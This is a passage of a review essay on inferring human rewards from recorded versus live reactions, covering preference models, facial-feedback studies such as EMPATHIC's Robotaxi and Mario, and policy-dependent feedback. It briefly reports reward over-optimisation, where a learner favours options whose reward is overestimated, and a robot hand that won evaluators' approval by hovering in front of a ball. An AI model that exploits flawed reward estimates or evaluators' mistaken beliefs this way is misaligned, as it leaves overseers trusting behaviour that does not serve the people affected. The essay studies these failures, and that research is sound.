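# Learning what people want from recorded reactions to fixed behaviour and from live interaction

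## Reward inference from recorded and from live reactions

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what they say and do. It is useful when engineers cannot write a goal down as a formula. Most people can tell whether a robot has scrambled an egg properly, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that it is not clear how to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. Researchers collect evidence of what people want in two ways. They can record people reacting to behaviour fixed in advance, such as a set of video clips, or they can let a person respond while the machine learns, so that each response changes what the machine does next. Recordings are usually cheaper and safer. It is harder to say how much they leave out, because the two methods differ in several ways at once.

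Suppose a self-driving car takes the same passenger to work every morning. A trajectory is the record of one drive, including every situation the car met and every turn it made. The car's policy is the rule it uses to choose turns. A reward function gives each drive a number for how much the passenger wants it. The passenger has never written that function down and probably could not, so the car has to estimate it from sighs, smiles, star ratings, or answers about which route was better.

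The policy determines which drives people can react to. In *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2023) write the probability of a trajectory as the product of the chance of the starting situation, the policy's probability for each action, and the world's probability for each situation that follows. A drive that needs a turn the policy never makes therefore has probability zero, even if the passenger would have enjoyed it.

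### From choices to rewards

Answers to "which was better?" are the easiest reactions to turn into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the chance that a person prefers A to B when A has reward r_A and B has reward r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose route A is worth 2 to the passenger and route B is worth 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the passenger should pick A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73% of the time. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, converting the gap in points between two players into the chance that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which would lower the 73% to about 71%.

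A learner runs the formula backwards, looking for the rewards that make the passenger's choices most probable. The probabilities depend only on the gap between rewards, so routes worth 12 and 11 also give 73%. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data* that any constant shift in the rewards cancels out. A thousand comparisons of A with B can therefore show that A beats B by one point, but not whether the passenger likes either of them.

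The usual version of the formula assumes that people compare clips of behaviour by adding up the reward in each, but they may judge clips in other ways. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a driving game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Two people with the same reward function can disagree about which clip is better, because one prefers the clip with more points and the other prefers the clip with better decisions on the way to the goal. The researchers could push people towards a given way of judging by showing them the underlying numbers or by training them, and in some settings by changing only the wording of the question. The training did not carry over to a new task, possibly because people were tired.

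### What a reaction depends on

Sighs and smiles need something more general than a formula for choices. One can treat any reaction as a draw from a probability distribution:

P(reaction | trajectory, reward function, the person's beliefs about the agent, the person's beliefs about their own role)

A person's reaction is treated as a random draw because the same passenger may sigh at a detour on Monday and ignore it on Tuesday. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed the faces of people watching a simulated taxi. In their model, the reaction depends on the trajectory, the hidden reward function, and the person's mental model of the task and of the agent's policy. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, would add how tired the person is and what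 the interface lets them see.

Evaluators' approval can be misleading when they are wrong about what the agent did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early simulation in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it had grasped it. Lang and Forré model such a rating as a sum over features of the behaviour, in which the degree to which the person believes each feature is present is multiplied by how much they like it. Designers who know that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball can attribute the approval to grasping and avoid rewarding hovering. Even if designers know the beliefs exactly, several reward functions may remain possible. This ambiguity disappears if the beliefs people form across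 all observations are varied enough to span the feature combinations that can occur.

People can also disagree about what behaviour will lead to. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) constructs an example in which two people want a robot to reach the same goal but have very different beliefs about how it can best get there. They choose differently between the same unfinished trajectories, but a learner that accounts for their beliefs recovers the same reward function from both. A learner that ignored their beliefs could easily infer that they want different things.

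People's reactions can also depend on whether they think they are training an AI. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to instil desired routines in AI. According to WashU, where the research was done, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and those who thought they were training an AI held out more consistently for a fair share, even when it cost them a few dollars. They kept doing so after learning that their decisions no longer trained anything. A learner that treated those rejections simply as evidence of how much a player values a dollar would misjudge that value. It is less clear which group's answers are better evidence of what people want from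 an AI, since the players who thought they were training one may have been showing how they would like it to behave.

Building the person's role into the learner does not always help. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a robot that assumes people are simply pursuing their goal with one that assumes they are teaching. The first robot did better even with people who were trying to teach, perhaps because they taught only some of the time.

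Both kinds of belief stay roughly constant in fixed-trajectory data, meaning reactions to behaviour chosen before learning began. Everyone in a recording session gets the same instructions, and nothing they do alters what they see, though viewers still form expectations over an hour of clips. The learner can then treat the beliefs as fixed, and its estimates remain valid as long as those beliefs don't change.

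During live interaction, a person's expectations change along with the system's behaviour. Once the car reliably avoids the motorway, the passenger may stop smiling when it does. The feedback is then policy-dependent, meaning that the same action draws a different reaction depending on how the car usually behaves. The passenger may also notice that sighs steer the car and start sighing on purpose, a possibility that Cui and colleagues list among the risks of their method. People's beliefs about a learner can also be wrong. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) analysed 30 people teaching a card-sorting rule to a virtual learner that replied after each card. The teachers chose more informative cards when the learner tracked what they seemed to believe it knew and spoke up about apparent mistakes in those beliefs.

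### Four differences

"Recorded" and "live" therefore bundle together four things that can vary separately:

1. Whose behaviour the person sees. Stored clips show whatever policy produced them. On-policy data show the behaviour of the policy now in training.
2. Whether the reaction changes what happens next.
3. What the person believes their role is. An observer, a judge and a teacher may react differently to the same drive.
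4. Whether the learner can choose what to show or ask. With passively collected demonstrations, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) points out, a robot has no chance to investigate the parts of the reward function it is unsure about.

The system that Christiano and colleagues built learns from live reactions, but the people reacting may never feel like teachers. A person compares pairs of clips of the policy's current behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The comparisons update a reward estimate, which is used to train the policy further, so the answers change the behaviour. The system selects the pairs on which several reward predictors disagree most, a crude method that made results worse on some tasks. The contractors who compared the clips did not need to understand the algorithm.

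Papers on language models often use "online" when no live person is involved. *BPO* (2024) calls a method online if it trains on responses sampled from intermediate versions of the model, on-policy if it consistently uses responses from the policy in training, and offline if it uses a static dataset. These definitions specify where the responses come from but not who judges them. Song and colleagues call a procedure online even though its reward model is learned entirely from stored preferences, because the language model then generates new responses for that reward model to score. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) allow "real-time feedback" to come from an AI annotator, and concede in a footnote that such methods are only partially online because the data arrive in batches. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025)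 also gets its "online AI reward" from a language model. The cost of human feedback explains much of this usage, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes collecting such feedback on every response as usually infeasible.

| Setting | Whose behaviour | Does a person's reaction change what follows? | The person's role | Does the learner choose what to show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
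| Faces filmed during preset drives | A policy fixed in advance | No | Observer with money at stake | No |
| Reward model from stored labels, then training on new responses | Stored responses for the labels, the current model's for the training | No | Annotator | No |
| New responses with an AI annotator | The current model's | No person reacts | None | Not in the basic method |
| Clips compared during training | The current policy's | Yes | Contractor comparing clips | Yes |

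### Reaction mappings and reward models

Reaction mappings and reward models can both be learned from reactions, and either can generalise or fail to. A reaction mapping estimates reward from a reaction, whatever behaviour caused it. For example, a certain kind of frown probably means that something bad has just happened. Cui and colleagues leave the task state and the agent's action out of the mapping's inputs so that a mapping learned on one task can be used on another. A reward model scores the behaviour itself, so it can score a drive whether or not anybody was in the car.

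If the car turns down a road that appears in no recording, a reaction mapping can still work as long as the passenger frowns at bad roads in the usual way, but only after someone has sat through the drive. A reward model can score the road beforehand, based on what it has in common with roads in the data. With a new passenger, the mapping may be wrong because the face is unfamiliar, and the reward model's scores will still reflect the previous passenger's tastes.

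Designers can use a mapping to label drives and then train a reward model on those labels, but the mapping's mistakes then become part of the training data. Success with either the mapping or the reward model is weak evidence about the other. If a mapping interprets frowns correctly on a new task, the meaning of a frown has carried over, but a reward model trained on those frowns may still score unseen behaviour incorrectly.

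### Three routes, two of them recorded

Suppose the passenger values route A at 2 and route B at 1, and the recordings show their reactions to both. (Comparisons alone would give only the difference between the two values, so assume that ratings have fixed the zero point.) The car could also take route C, but no recorded drive did. One reward model values C at -5 and another at +5. Both fit every recorded reaction equally well, and more recordings of A and B cannot show which is right. But the car would take A every day under the first model and C every day under the second.

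If the passenger hates C, at -5, the car that takes it has over-optimised. Its estimated reward rises from 2 to 5 while the true reward falls from 2 to -5. This is worse than ordinary bad luck, because a car looking for the highest score tends to choose options whose estimated reward is too high. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) connects over-optimisation in language models with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

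The recordings do not cover the behaviour that the new policy would produce. Song and colleagues measure coverage by dividing the new policy's probability of each response by its probability in the data and taking the largest ratio. If half the recordings show A and half show B, a policy that always takes A has a ratio of 1 / 0.5, or 2. A policy that always takes C has no finite ratio, because C has zero probability in the data. If C made up one recording in a hundred, the ratio would be 100. A reward model with an average squared error of only 0.01 across those recordings could still be wrong about C by a whole point, the entire gap between A and B.

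However, the reward for a route can sometimes be inferred without recordings of it. Suppose A is all motorway, C is all back streets and B is half of each, and the passenger's reward changes in proportion to the share of back streets. If moving from A to B lowers the reward by one point, moving from B to C lowers it by another, so C must be worth 0, which rules out both -5 and +5. Song and colleagues work through a similar case, with three responses and data on only two. They also simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers, with 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. The best response appeared in none of the comparisons, but training through a reward model still raised its probability. So did direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on stored preferences without a separate reward model. In another simulation, they treated 500 responses as unrelated to one another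 and gave DPO data on half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although their rewards could have been arbitrarily bad.

A lot therefore depends on how the routes are described. If C passes a school at drop-off time and neither A nor B does, the back-street rule still gives 0, and nothing in the recordings would reveal the mistake.

A live passenger can expose a wrong score for C. If the car scores C at +5, it takes C, gets a complaint and lowers the score after one bad drive. (In medicine or robotics, even one such mistake may be unacceptable, which is one reason Prudencio and colleagues give for learning from stored data.) If the car scores C at -5, it never takes C. Even if the passenger would have loved C, the car won't find out from years of live commuting along A unless it can deliberately try C or ask.

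## Robotaxi: faces recorded while an agent followed preset routes

In 2020, Cui and colleagues tried to learn from the facial reactions of people who had not been asked to teach or even to react. Their method, EMPATHIC, has two stages. First, people watch an agent whose rewards the researchers already know, and a neural network learns to predict those rewards from the people's faces. Second, the network uses faces to estimate rewards the agent has not been given. Nearly all the data came from people watching behaviour fixed in advance, so the experiment is a fair test of how much can be learned from recorded faces.

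### A taxi with three goals

The researchers built a simple game called Robotaxi. A yellow bus drives around an 8-by-8 grid for 200 steps, going straight, left or right at each one. Picking up a passenger earns 6 points, hitting a roadblock loses 1 and hitting a parked car loses 5. Each drive starts with two objects of each kind on the map. When the bus reaches an object, the object disappears, and another of the same kind appears somewhere else two steps later.

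Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, each watched three drives, with each point worth a dollar. Everyone started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a vehicle for each drive, won or lost chips according to how the vehicle did, and exchanged the chips for a gift card at the end. To train a network to turn faces into rewards, researchers need to know what each event was worth to the person making the face, but people bring their own tastes to a game. Some might otherwise enjoy watching a bus hit parked cars, so losing $5 for each crash gave them a reason to mind.

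Participants also chose their vehicle before each drive, but the choice changed only its appearance. Cui and colleagues hoped that choosing would make people care more about the result. Participants had driven the bus themselves in a practice session, so they knew the rules before they were filmed watching. The instructions said that their reactions would be recorded "for research purposes" and did not suggest that a machine would learn from them.

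A competent agent would have collected passengers and avoided everything else, leaving almost no footage of people reacting to a crash. Cui and colleagues therefore wrote three policies that headed for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars respectively. Each was close to the best possible policy for someone who valued that object at +6. The agent picked a policy at random at the start and again after every object it hit. It also had a 10% chance of picking again at every step in between, because the researchers suspected that people would react more when an agent with an obvious plan suddenly changed course.

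If the bus usually reaches the object it is heading for, about a third of the events are worth +6, a third -1 and a third -5. Measured by event, this is very good coverage. A policy that collects only passengers produces +6 events with probability 1, compared with about 1/3 in the recordings, so its coverage ratio is about 3, and no other policy in the game has a higher ratio.

The recordings cover sequences of events much less well. No recorded drive shows a bus that gradually improves, or one that has done well for so long that a viewer would hardly smile at another passenger.

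### From a face to a ranking

The reaction mapping starts from video at 30 frames a second. In each frame, OpenFace, a face-analysis program, measures the activity of facial muscles, such as those that lower the brow, and the direction the head is pointing. To detect nods and shakes, the system subtracts the head's recent average position and calculates how quickly the head moved back and forth over the last 50 frames. It then merges neighbouring frames, keeping the highest value of each measurement so that brief twitches aren't lost.

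The system must next match each event to a stretch of video. People often react late, and sometimes early because they can see a crash coming. Two authors marked gestures in the videos by hand and found that reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. An automated search over windows in that range chose one that began at the event and ran for 12 merged frames after it. The estimate therefore always arrives slightly late, and a wince just before the crash contributes little to it.

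A small neural network takes the measurements from this window and gives a probability for each of the three rewards. Training penalises wrong answers, with an extra penalty when the sign is wrong. The network is also trained to predict the gestures that the annotators marked, which helps because the dataset is small.

The network receives only the face, not the map or the bus's last move. In Robotaxi the object determines the reward exactly, so a network with the map could learn that parked cars mean -5 and ignore the face. It would predict rewards perfectly in the game but be useless anywhere else. A network given only the face must learn something about faces, which might still hold when the same person watches a different machine.

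One face is weak evidence, so the system combines many. Suppose it knows that one kind of object is worth +6, one -1 and one -5, but not which is which. There are six possible rankings, and each starts with probability 1/6. The bus hits a blue object, and the network gives the viewer's face a 50% chance of being a reaction to +6, 20% to -1 and 30% to -5. The system then applies this rule:

P(ranking | event, reaction) ∝ P(event | reaction, ranking) × P(ranking)

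The system multiplies the two rankings in which blue is worth +6 by 0.5, the two in which blue is worth -1 by 0.2, and the two in which blue is worth -5 by 0.3. The first two rise to 25% each. Suppose the bus then hits a red object, and the network gives 10%, 30% and 60% for +6, -1 and -5. The ranking with blue at +6, green at -1 and red at -5 now has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The weights of all six rankings add up to 0.71, so this ranking's probability is about 42%. After a whole drive, the system takes the most probable ranking as its answer.

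### What the update assumes about reactions

Cui and colleagues prove this rule in an appendix. The proof assumes that P(reaction | ranking) = P(reaction), which means that people would make the same mix of faces over a drive whatever the objects were worth to them. Their reason is that the viewer observes the reward.

This assumption is reasonable for the preset agent, which divides its time about equally among the three kinds of object. Even a viewer who gained from parked cars and lost from passengers would see about as many gains and losses as everyone else. But if the bus collected passengers nine times out of ten, a viewer who earns money from passengers would see almost constant gains, and one who pays for them would see almost constant losses. Their faces over the drive would presumably look quite different, so the assumption would fail. The same problem will arise with any agent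 that learns successfully, because it learns to favour one kind of object.

The rule can still work however often the bus now hits each object. If the three rewards were equally common in the training data, the network's probability for each reward is proportional to the chance of seeing that face given that reward, and Bayes' rule needs only this chance. However, the chance has to stay the same as the agent changes. Picking up a passenger has to produce the same range of faces when it is the tenth pickup in a row as when it comes between two crashes. The preset agent almost never picked up ten in a row, so the recordings could not test this. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that changing expectations probably affect reactions and that their model leaves them out.

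### How much the faces revealed

Before using a network to rank the three objects, the six authors tried it themselves. They watched one shortened drive from each participant, with the participant's face shown alongside and coloured masks hiding what the objects were, and then ranked the objects. They scored each ranking with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of objects in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores -1 and guessing averages 0.

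The six authors averaged 0.21, with scores ranging from -0.18 to 0.57. After the analysis corrected for the number of people tested, only the highest score was significantly better than guessing. The faces evidently contained information about the rewards, but most of the authors couldn't extract much of it, even though they had designed the experiment.

The network did better than guessing on drives held back from training (p = 0.0024, or p = 0.0207 without the gesture-prediction task). It had trained on other drives from the same people, so the test did not involve new faces. On the drives the researchers had judged themselves, the network generally did poorly with the participants they had found hard to read.

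Smiles made up a large share of all the gestures but had no strong link to either good or bad events. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval, which in this game would have rewarded many crashes. Frowns were more useful and tended to begin about a second and a half after a loss, and nods followed gains in the same way.

Gestures also showed whether a reward was positive or negative better than they showed its size. The timing of most gestures looked much the same around a loss of $1 as around a loss of $5. The same weakness appeared when the researchers started the inference from six different initial beliefs. The inference eventually found the true ranking in four of the six cases. The hardest starting point was 90% confidence in a ranking that put passengers on top but reversed the two losses.

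Cui and colleagues also tried to predict an action's value, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, and its advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the agent would get on average from that situation. Either prediction would let the agent learn from a grimace at a bad turn, without waiting for the crash. But the models began to overfit as soon as they began to learn, and on new data they never did better than predicting the average.

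The paper's explanation is that a face hardly changes from one step to the next, while the value attached to it can change a lot. Rewarded events are easier to recognise because uneventful steps usually separate them. The mapping can therefore detect a reaction to a crash but not to the decision that led to it. This matters little in Robotaxi, where a crash soon follows the wrong turn. It would matter more if, for example, a route seemed fine for 20 minutes and then made the passenger miss a train.

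### The same people watching a robot arm

Fourteen of the participants also watched a robot arm sort rubbish. They earned $2 when it put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. Each person watched seven of eight preset trajectories, all under 20 seconds long. The arm replayed fixed motor commands, and the researchers threw out any run with a visible error, such as a failed grasp.

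The mapping's three reward classes did not fit a task with different rewards, so Cui and colleagues kept only the split between positive and negative and used it as a "positivity score". They suspected that people were reacting to a whole action, such as picking up a bottle and dropping it in the bin, which takes much longer than the window chosen for Robotaxi. They therefore averaged the score over the entire trajectory, and then over everyone who had watched it.

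The ranking of the eight trajectories by this average agreed fairly well with their ranking by money earned (tau = 0.70, p = 0.034). The averages ranged only from 0.045 to 0.163, so their order is more informative than their values. Even so, a network trained on reactions to a cartoon bus picked up something about what people wanted from a real robot arm, which is good evidence that recorded reactions can carry over to a new task.

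But the reaction mapping was what carried over, so scoring a ninth trajectory would still have needed viewers, and nobody used the scores to train the arm. Apart from the task, almost everything about the situation stayed the same. The viewers were people whose faces the network had already seen in training, and they were still observers with money at stake.

### Ten sessions with a taxi that learned

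Cui and colleagues ran one small test in which the reactions changed the agent's behaviour. They trained a single mapping on all the Robotaxi recordings and used it with ten new people, one drive each. The bus kept a probability for each of the six rankings, updated the probabilities from the viewer's facial reactions, and drove according to the most probable ranking.

In nine of the ten sessions the bus earned more than a random policy, and in eight the difference was statistically significant. In seven, the ranking with the highest probability at the end led to the best behaviour. Picking a ranking at random would achieve this only a third of the time, because two of the six rankings put passengers on top and either one is enough. In three sessions, the system had come to assign a high probability to passengers being best, although which of the two losses was worse could still be uncertain.

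Because of social distancing in 2020, the researchers recruited friends and ran the sessions in their own homes. The participants were not paid and had no practice drive, so they had less reason to care about the bus and understood the rules less well. The researchers suspect, plausibly, that both made the results worse. Friends may also have been unusually attentive viewers. In 2021 the group presented a video of the live system, *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*.

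The test shows that a mapping learned from recordings made with a preset agent can guide a different agent live, with new people. The mapping worked well enough to steer the new agent even though that agent acted on its current estimate of what was best, and so behaved differently from anything in the recordings.

The game did make this easier. A learner that wrongly favours parked cars drives into them and gets frowns. Since the system assumes that exactly one kind of object is worth +6, every frown at a parked car makes passengers and roadblocks look more promising. The learner therefore can't easily get stuck ignoring the best option, unlike a car that wrongly scored route C at -5. If there were thousands of possible rewards and no guarantee that any of them was good, frowns at one option would give little information about what to try next.

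The test also did not establish whether the viewers' faces changed as the bus improved. Each session lasted only one drive, and Cui and colleagues did not report whether a passenger late in a good drive drew a weaker reaction than an early one. In another appendix, they say they expect learning from recorded faces to differ from learning in which the agent updates its policy from live reactions. The ten sessions could not measure that difference, because they changed the viewers, the pay and the practice as well as the agent. One way to isolate it would be to record the learning bus's drives during one group's sessions, show those recordings to a second group, and compare the two groups' faces. Both groups would then see the same drives, which only the first group's reactions would have shaped.

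### Mario and the replay problem

In a much larger study, people taught an agent live, but the study could not test live learning from their faces. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 498 of whom produced usable data. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play a version of the video game Super Mario, pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. The agent learned to predict the visitor's feedback for each action in each situation and chose the action with the highest predicted feedback. A camera filmed the visitor's face throughout.

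The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would train Mario too. In fact, only the keys had any effect, because reading faces accurately in real time in a busy museum was too difficult. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard comparing them with the family or friends training alongside them.

Afterwards, Li and colleagues trained a network to tell from two seconds of video around each keypress whether the trainer had pressed reward or punish. Tested on people who were not in the training data, it was right 66% of the time for visitors with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, 70% with the instruction, 73% with the leaderboard and 78% with both. Guessing would have given about 50%. People who believed their faces counted moved them more, as did people who were competing. A person's beliefs about their role can therefore change how much a network can learn from video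 of their face, and a mapping trained on people performing for the camera may do worse on people who have forgotten it is there.

Li and colleagues then wanted to know whether Mario could have learned from the faces alone. They went back through each recorded session and replaced every keypress with the network's guess from the face. A new learner trained on the result, and every 200 steps they tested its policy on 20 games. In three of the four groups, it did only slightly better than a learner given random feedback. In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard it reached about 10 points. A learner given the true keypresses, reduced to plain reward or punishment, reached about 20. (Finishing a level is worth 100.)

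They concluded that learning from faces alone is possible, with much room for improvement. The replay shows that the guesses contained enough information to improve a policy, but it can't show how well a person would have taught Mario with their face, because the new learner never controlled what happened in the recording.

Suppose that halfway through a recorded session, Mario jumps over a pit and the trainer smiles. The Mario in the recording had learned from keypresses. The new learner has had noisier feedback, and by this point its policy might be to run straight into the pit. The recording contains no fall and no reaction to one, so the learner receives the next situation, action and smile as if it had made the jump itself. It acts on its own policy only in the test games, when nobody is watching.

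A live trainer who had seen the learner fall three times might grimace harder, concentrate on teaching the jump, laugh, or leave for another exhibit. Some of these reactions would help the learner and others would ruin its training, and we can't tell from the recording which would have happened. Results from replay could therefore overstate or understate how well the learner would do with a live trainer, since replay carries it past its own mistakes but gives it no one to correct them.

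Trainers in the same study seemed to adapt what they taught. Once Mario could run to the right, many moved on to more complicated behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns no points, and scores fell. A trainer whose Mario was still falling into pits might never have got as far as mushrooms. In the later part of each recording, the trainer is therefore teaching an agent with different abilities from the one now learning from the recording.

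The replay also relied on the trainer's keypresses for timing, because the network evaluated the face only at moments when the trainer had pressed a key. A system with only the face to go on would have to work out which smiles were reactions to Mario.

Li and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that a new experiment with live faces would have been ideal but was too expensive, partly because people smile for many reasons unrelated to the agent. They also point out that the recorded situations and actions came from the agent trained by keypresses.

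Replaying recorded reactions is less of a problem for the ranking test in Robotaxi. A passenger was worth $6 to the viewer whatever the bus did next, so researchers can estimate that value from old footage if they interpret the faces correctly. It is harder to use a recorded lesson to work out how the lesson would have gone with a different learner, because that depends on events that never happened.

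### Faces and live robots since 2020

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, used a face model trained on earlier recordings to let a robot arm respond to people's reactions as it worked. When the model detected a likely reaction to an error and the arm had just been moving, the robot paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person answered that nothing was wrong, the detector became less sensitive for a while. If something was wrong, the robot apologised and carried out a recovery that the researchers had programmed.

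Of 28 participants, 14 used the robot that watched for reactions and 14 used one that waited for people to report errors. The first robot caught every error in both an assembly task and a packing task. Faces triggered roughly a quarter of its detections in assembly and nearly half in packing, although the face model was trained only on an assembly task. This is further evidence that a reaction mapping can carry over to a new task, this time in a live setting.

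The experiment also found an effect that would not show up in recordings of people watching. Participants who reported errors aloud did so sooner to the robot that asked questions, after about 10 seconds compared with 11 in assembly, and 4 compared with 7 in packing. By responding to people's reactions, the robot had changed how they behaved towards it. But it learned no new policy from those reactions, which changed only the sensitivity of its detector. Each person used the robot in a single session, and the researchers caution that reactions may change over longer use as people revise their expectations.

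There are signs of this even when the robot learns nothing. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes. The 49 people who used it reacted to 42 of its 43 errors. As in Robotaxi, smiles were almost useless for identifying errors, because people smiled at 60% of the errors and also smiled at other moments in 62% of the interactions. Grimaces were rarer but far more informative, appearing at 21% of errors and never otherwise.

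Seven people came back to the robot, and three of them reacted when it did not repeat a mistake they remembered. "Oh it worked this time," one said. Picking up a capsule correctly meant more to somebody who had seen the robot fail at it. The Robotaxi update cannot account for this kind of change in what an event means to a person.

Reactions can also fade. Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, filmed 72 people playing six rounds of Space Invaders with a robot whose spaceship sometimes crossed the screen to help them. Players' faces moved more in response to these visits in the third and fourth games than in the last two. The comparison is imperfect because the later visits came only after the robot had finished its own side, but faces were also less active on the third visit of game four than on the first visit of game three. Forty other people, photographed by a different robot,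 became very slightly less expressive over that robot's 24 actions. As reactions fade, a system that treats a blank face as a sign that nothing good or bad has happened will get less evidence from people's faces.

Software may detect no expression on a passenger's face even during an uncomfortable drive. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) analysed the drive that caused the most discomfort, in which the car had a dynamic driving style and a pedestrian crossed the road. The software classified 15 of the 24 participants' faces as neutral throughout. Better sensors may recover some of what such software misses. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) reconstructed facial movements from a neck-worn camera pointed at the chin, and detected robot errors better than standard methods did. The method generalised best to new data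 from the same people, which suggests that it would still need some calibration for each new passenger.

Other researchers have looked for reactions that are easier to collect than faces. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded mouse movements and gaze while people compared chatbot answers. Adding these signals raised accuracy from 55% to 64% in predicting which answer a person preferred. But the model, like a reaction mapping, needs the reaction as an input, so users would have to read any new answers that training produced.

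*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of EMPATHIC's two lead authors, studies learning during live collaboration without using faces. People assembled pizzas with a robot, which estimated their preferences from their button presses and what they did with the food. Combining the two gave better estimates in simulations, and sessions with real people showed a similar trend. A person's next move in a shared task is often easier to interpret than a smile, because the robot can compare it with the other moves available.

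## The virtual dog: feedback that depends on what the learner did before

The Robotaxi recordings could not show whether people smile less strongly at a pickup once the bus has become good at the task. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had already studied a similar question using ratings instead of facial expressions. They asked people to rate the same step by a virtual dog and varied what the dog had done before it.

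### One step after three histories

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They had to teach the dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step they moved a slider, with scolding and a mild electric shock on one side and praise and treats on the other. The researchers coded the slider positions from -50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

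Participants heard that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

Everyone then trained a dog for three walks. On the first two, the dog behaved badly for one group, alright for another and well for the third. On the last walk, every dog took the alright route, so its first step was the same for all three groups.

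| The dog's first two walks | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Good | -10.8 | -18 |

Ratings after bad walks differed significantly from those in each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings varied a lot within each group. After bad walks the median was well above the mean, so a minority must have punished the step quite heavily.

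Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, but fatigue could also explain that decline. Fatigue is a poor explanation here, because all three groups were on their third walk, and a tired trainer would be more likely to leave the slider alone than to switch from praise to punishment.

The dog did not learn from the ratings, because the researchers had programmed all three walks in advance. These are fixed-trajectory data from people who believed they were teaching, so a preset sequence can reveal policy-dependent feedback without a live learner. People's standards can also change even when the behaviour they are judging is fixed in advance. The study had no group that only watched, so we don't know whether observers would have changed their standards too. The returning visitor who was pleased that the coffee robot "worked this time" suggests that some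 would.

The histories may have affected people in more than one way. When a dog improved after two walks of scolding, it seemed to be responding to its trainer, so people may have praised it partly for listening. Exasperation may explain some of the -18.3 for a dog that took the same detour a third time, since it had apparently ignored its trainer.

### Better or worse than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles the advantage function, one of the quantities that Cui and colleagues failed to predict from faces:

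A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its usual policy afterwards. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the available actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one under that policy.

Suppose a dog can take three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and its later behaviour stays the same. If it takes the worst action 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, V is 0.98 × 0 + 0.01 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.15. The middle action earns 5 - 0.15 = 4.85. If the dog takes the best action 98% of the time instead, V is 9.85 and the middle action earns -4.85.

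| The learner usually takes | Feedback on the worst action | Feedback on the middle action | Feedback on the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst action | -0.15 | +4.85 | +9.85 |
| The middle action | -5 | 0 | +5 |
| The best action | -9.85 | -4.85 | +0.15 |

Praise for the best action falls from 9.85 to 0.15 as the action becomes a habit, though its value stays at 10. Animal trainers similarly learn to praise a clumsy attempt while it is an improvement, punish it once the animal can do better, and gradually reduce praise for what the animal already does reliably.

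The ratings of the dog only partly fit this model. Their sign changes between the bad and good histories, as the model predicts. But a step that repeats the dog's usual behaviour has an advantage of about zero, and participants rated it -18.3. People may compare an action partly with the learner's record and partly with the behaviour they are trying to teach, in which case they would still punish a familiar detour somewhat.

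### COACH and TAMER

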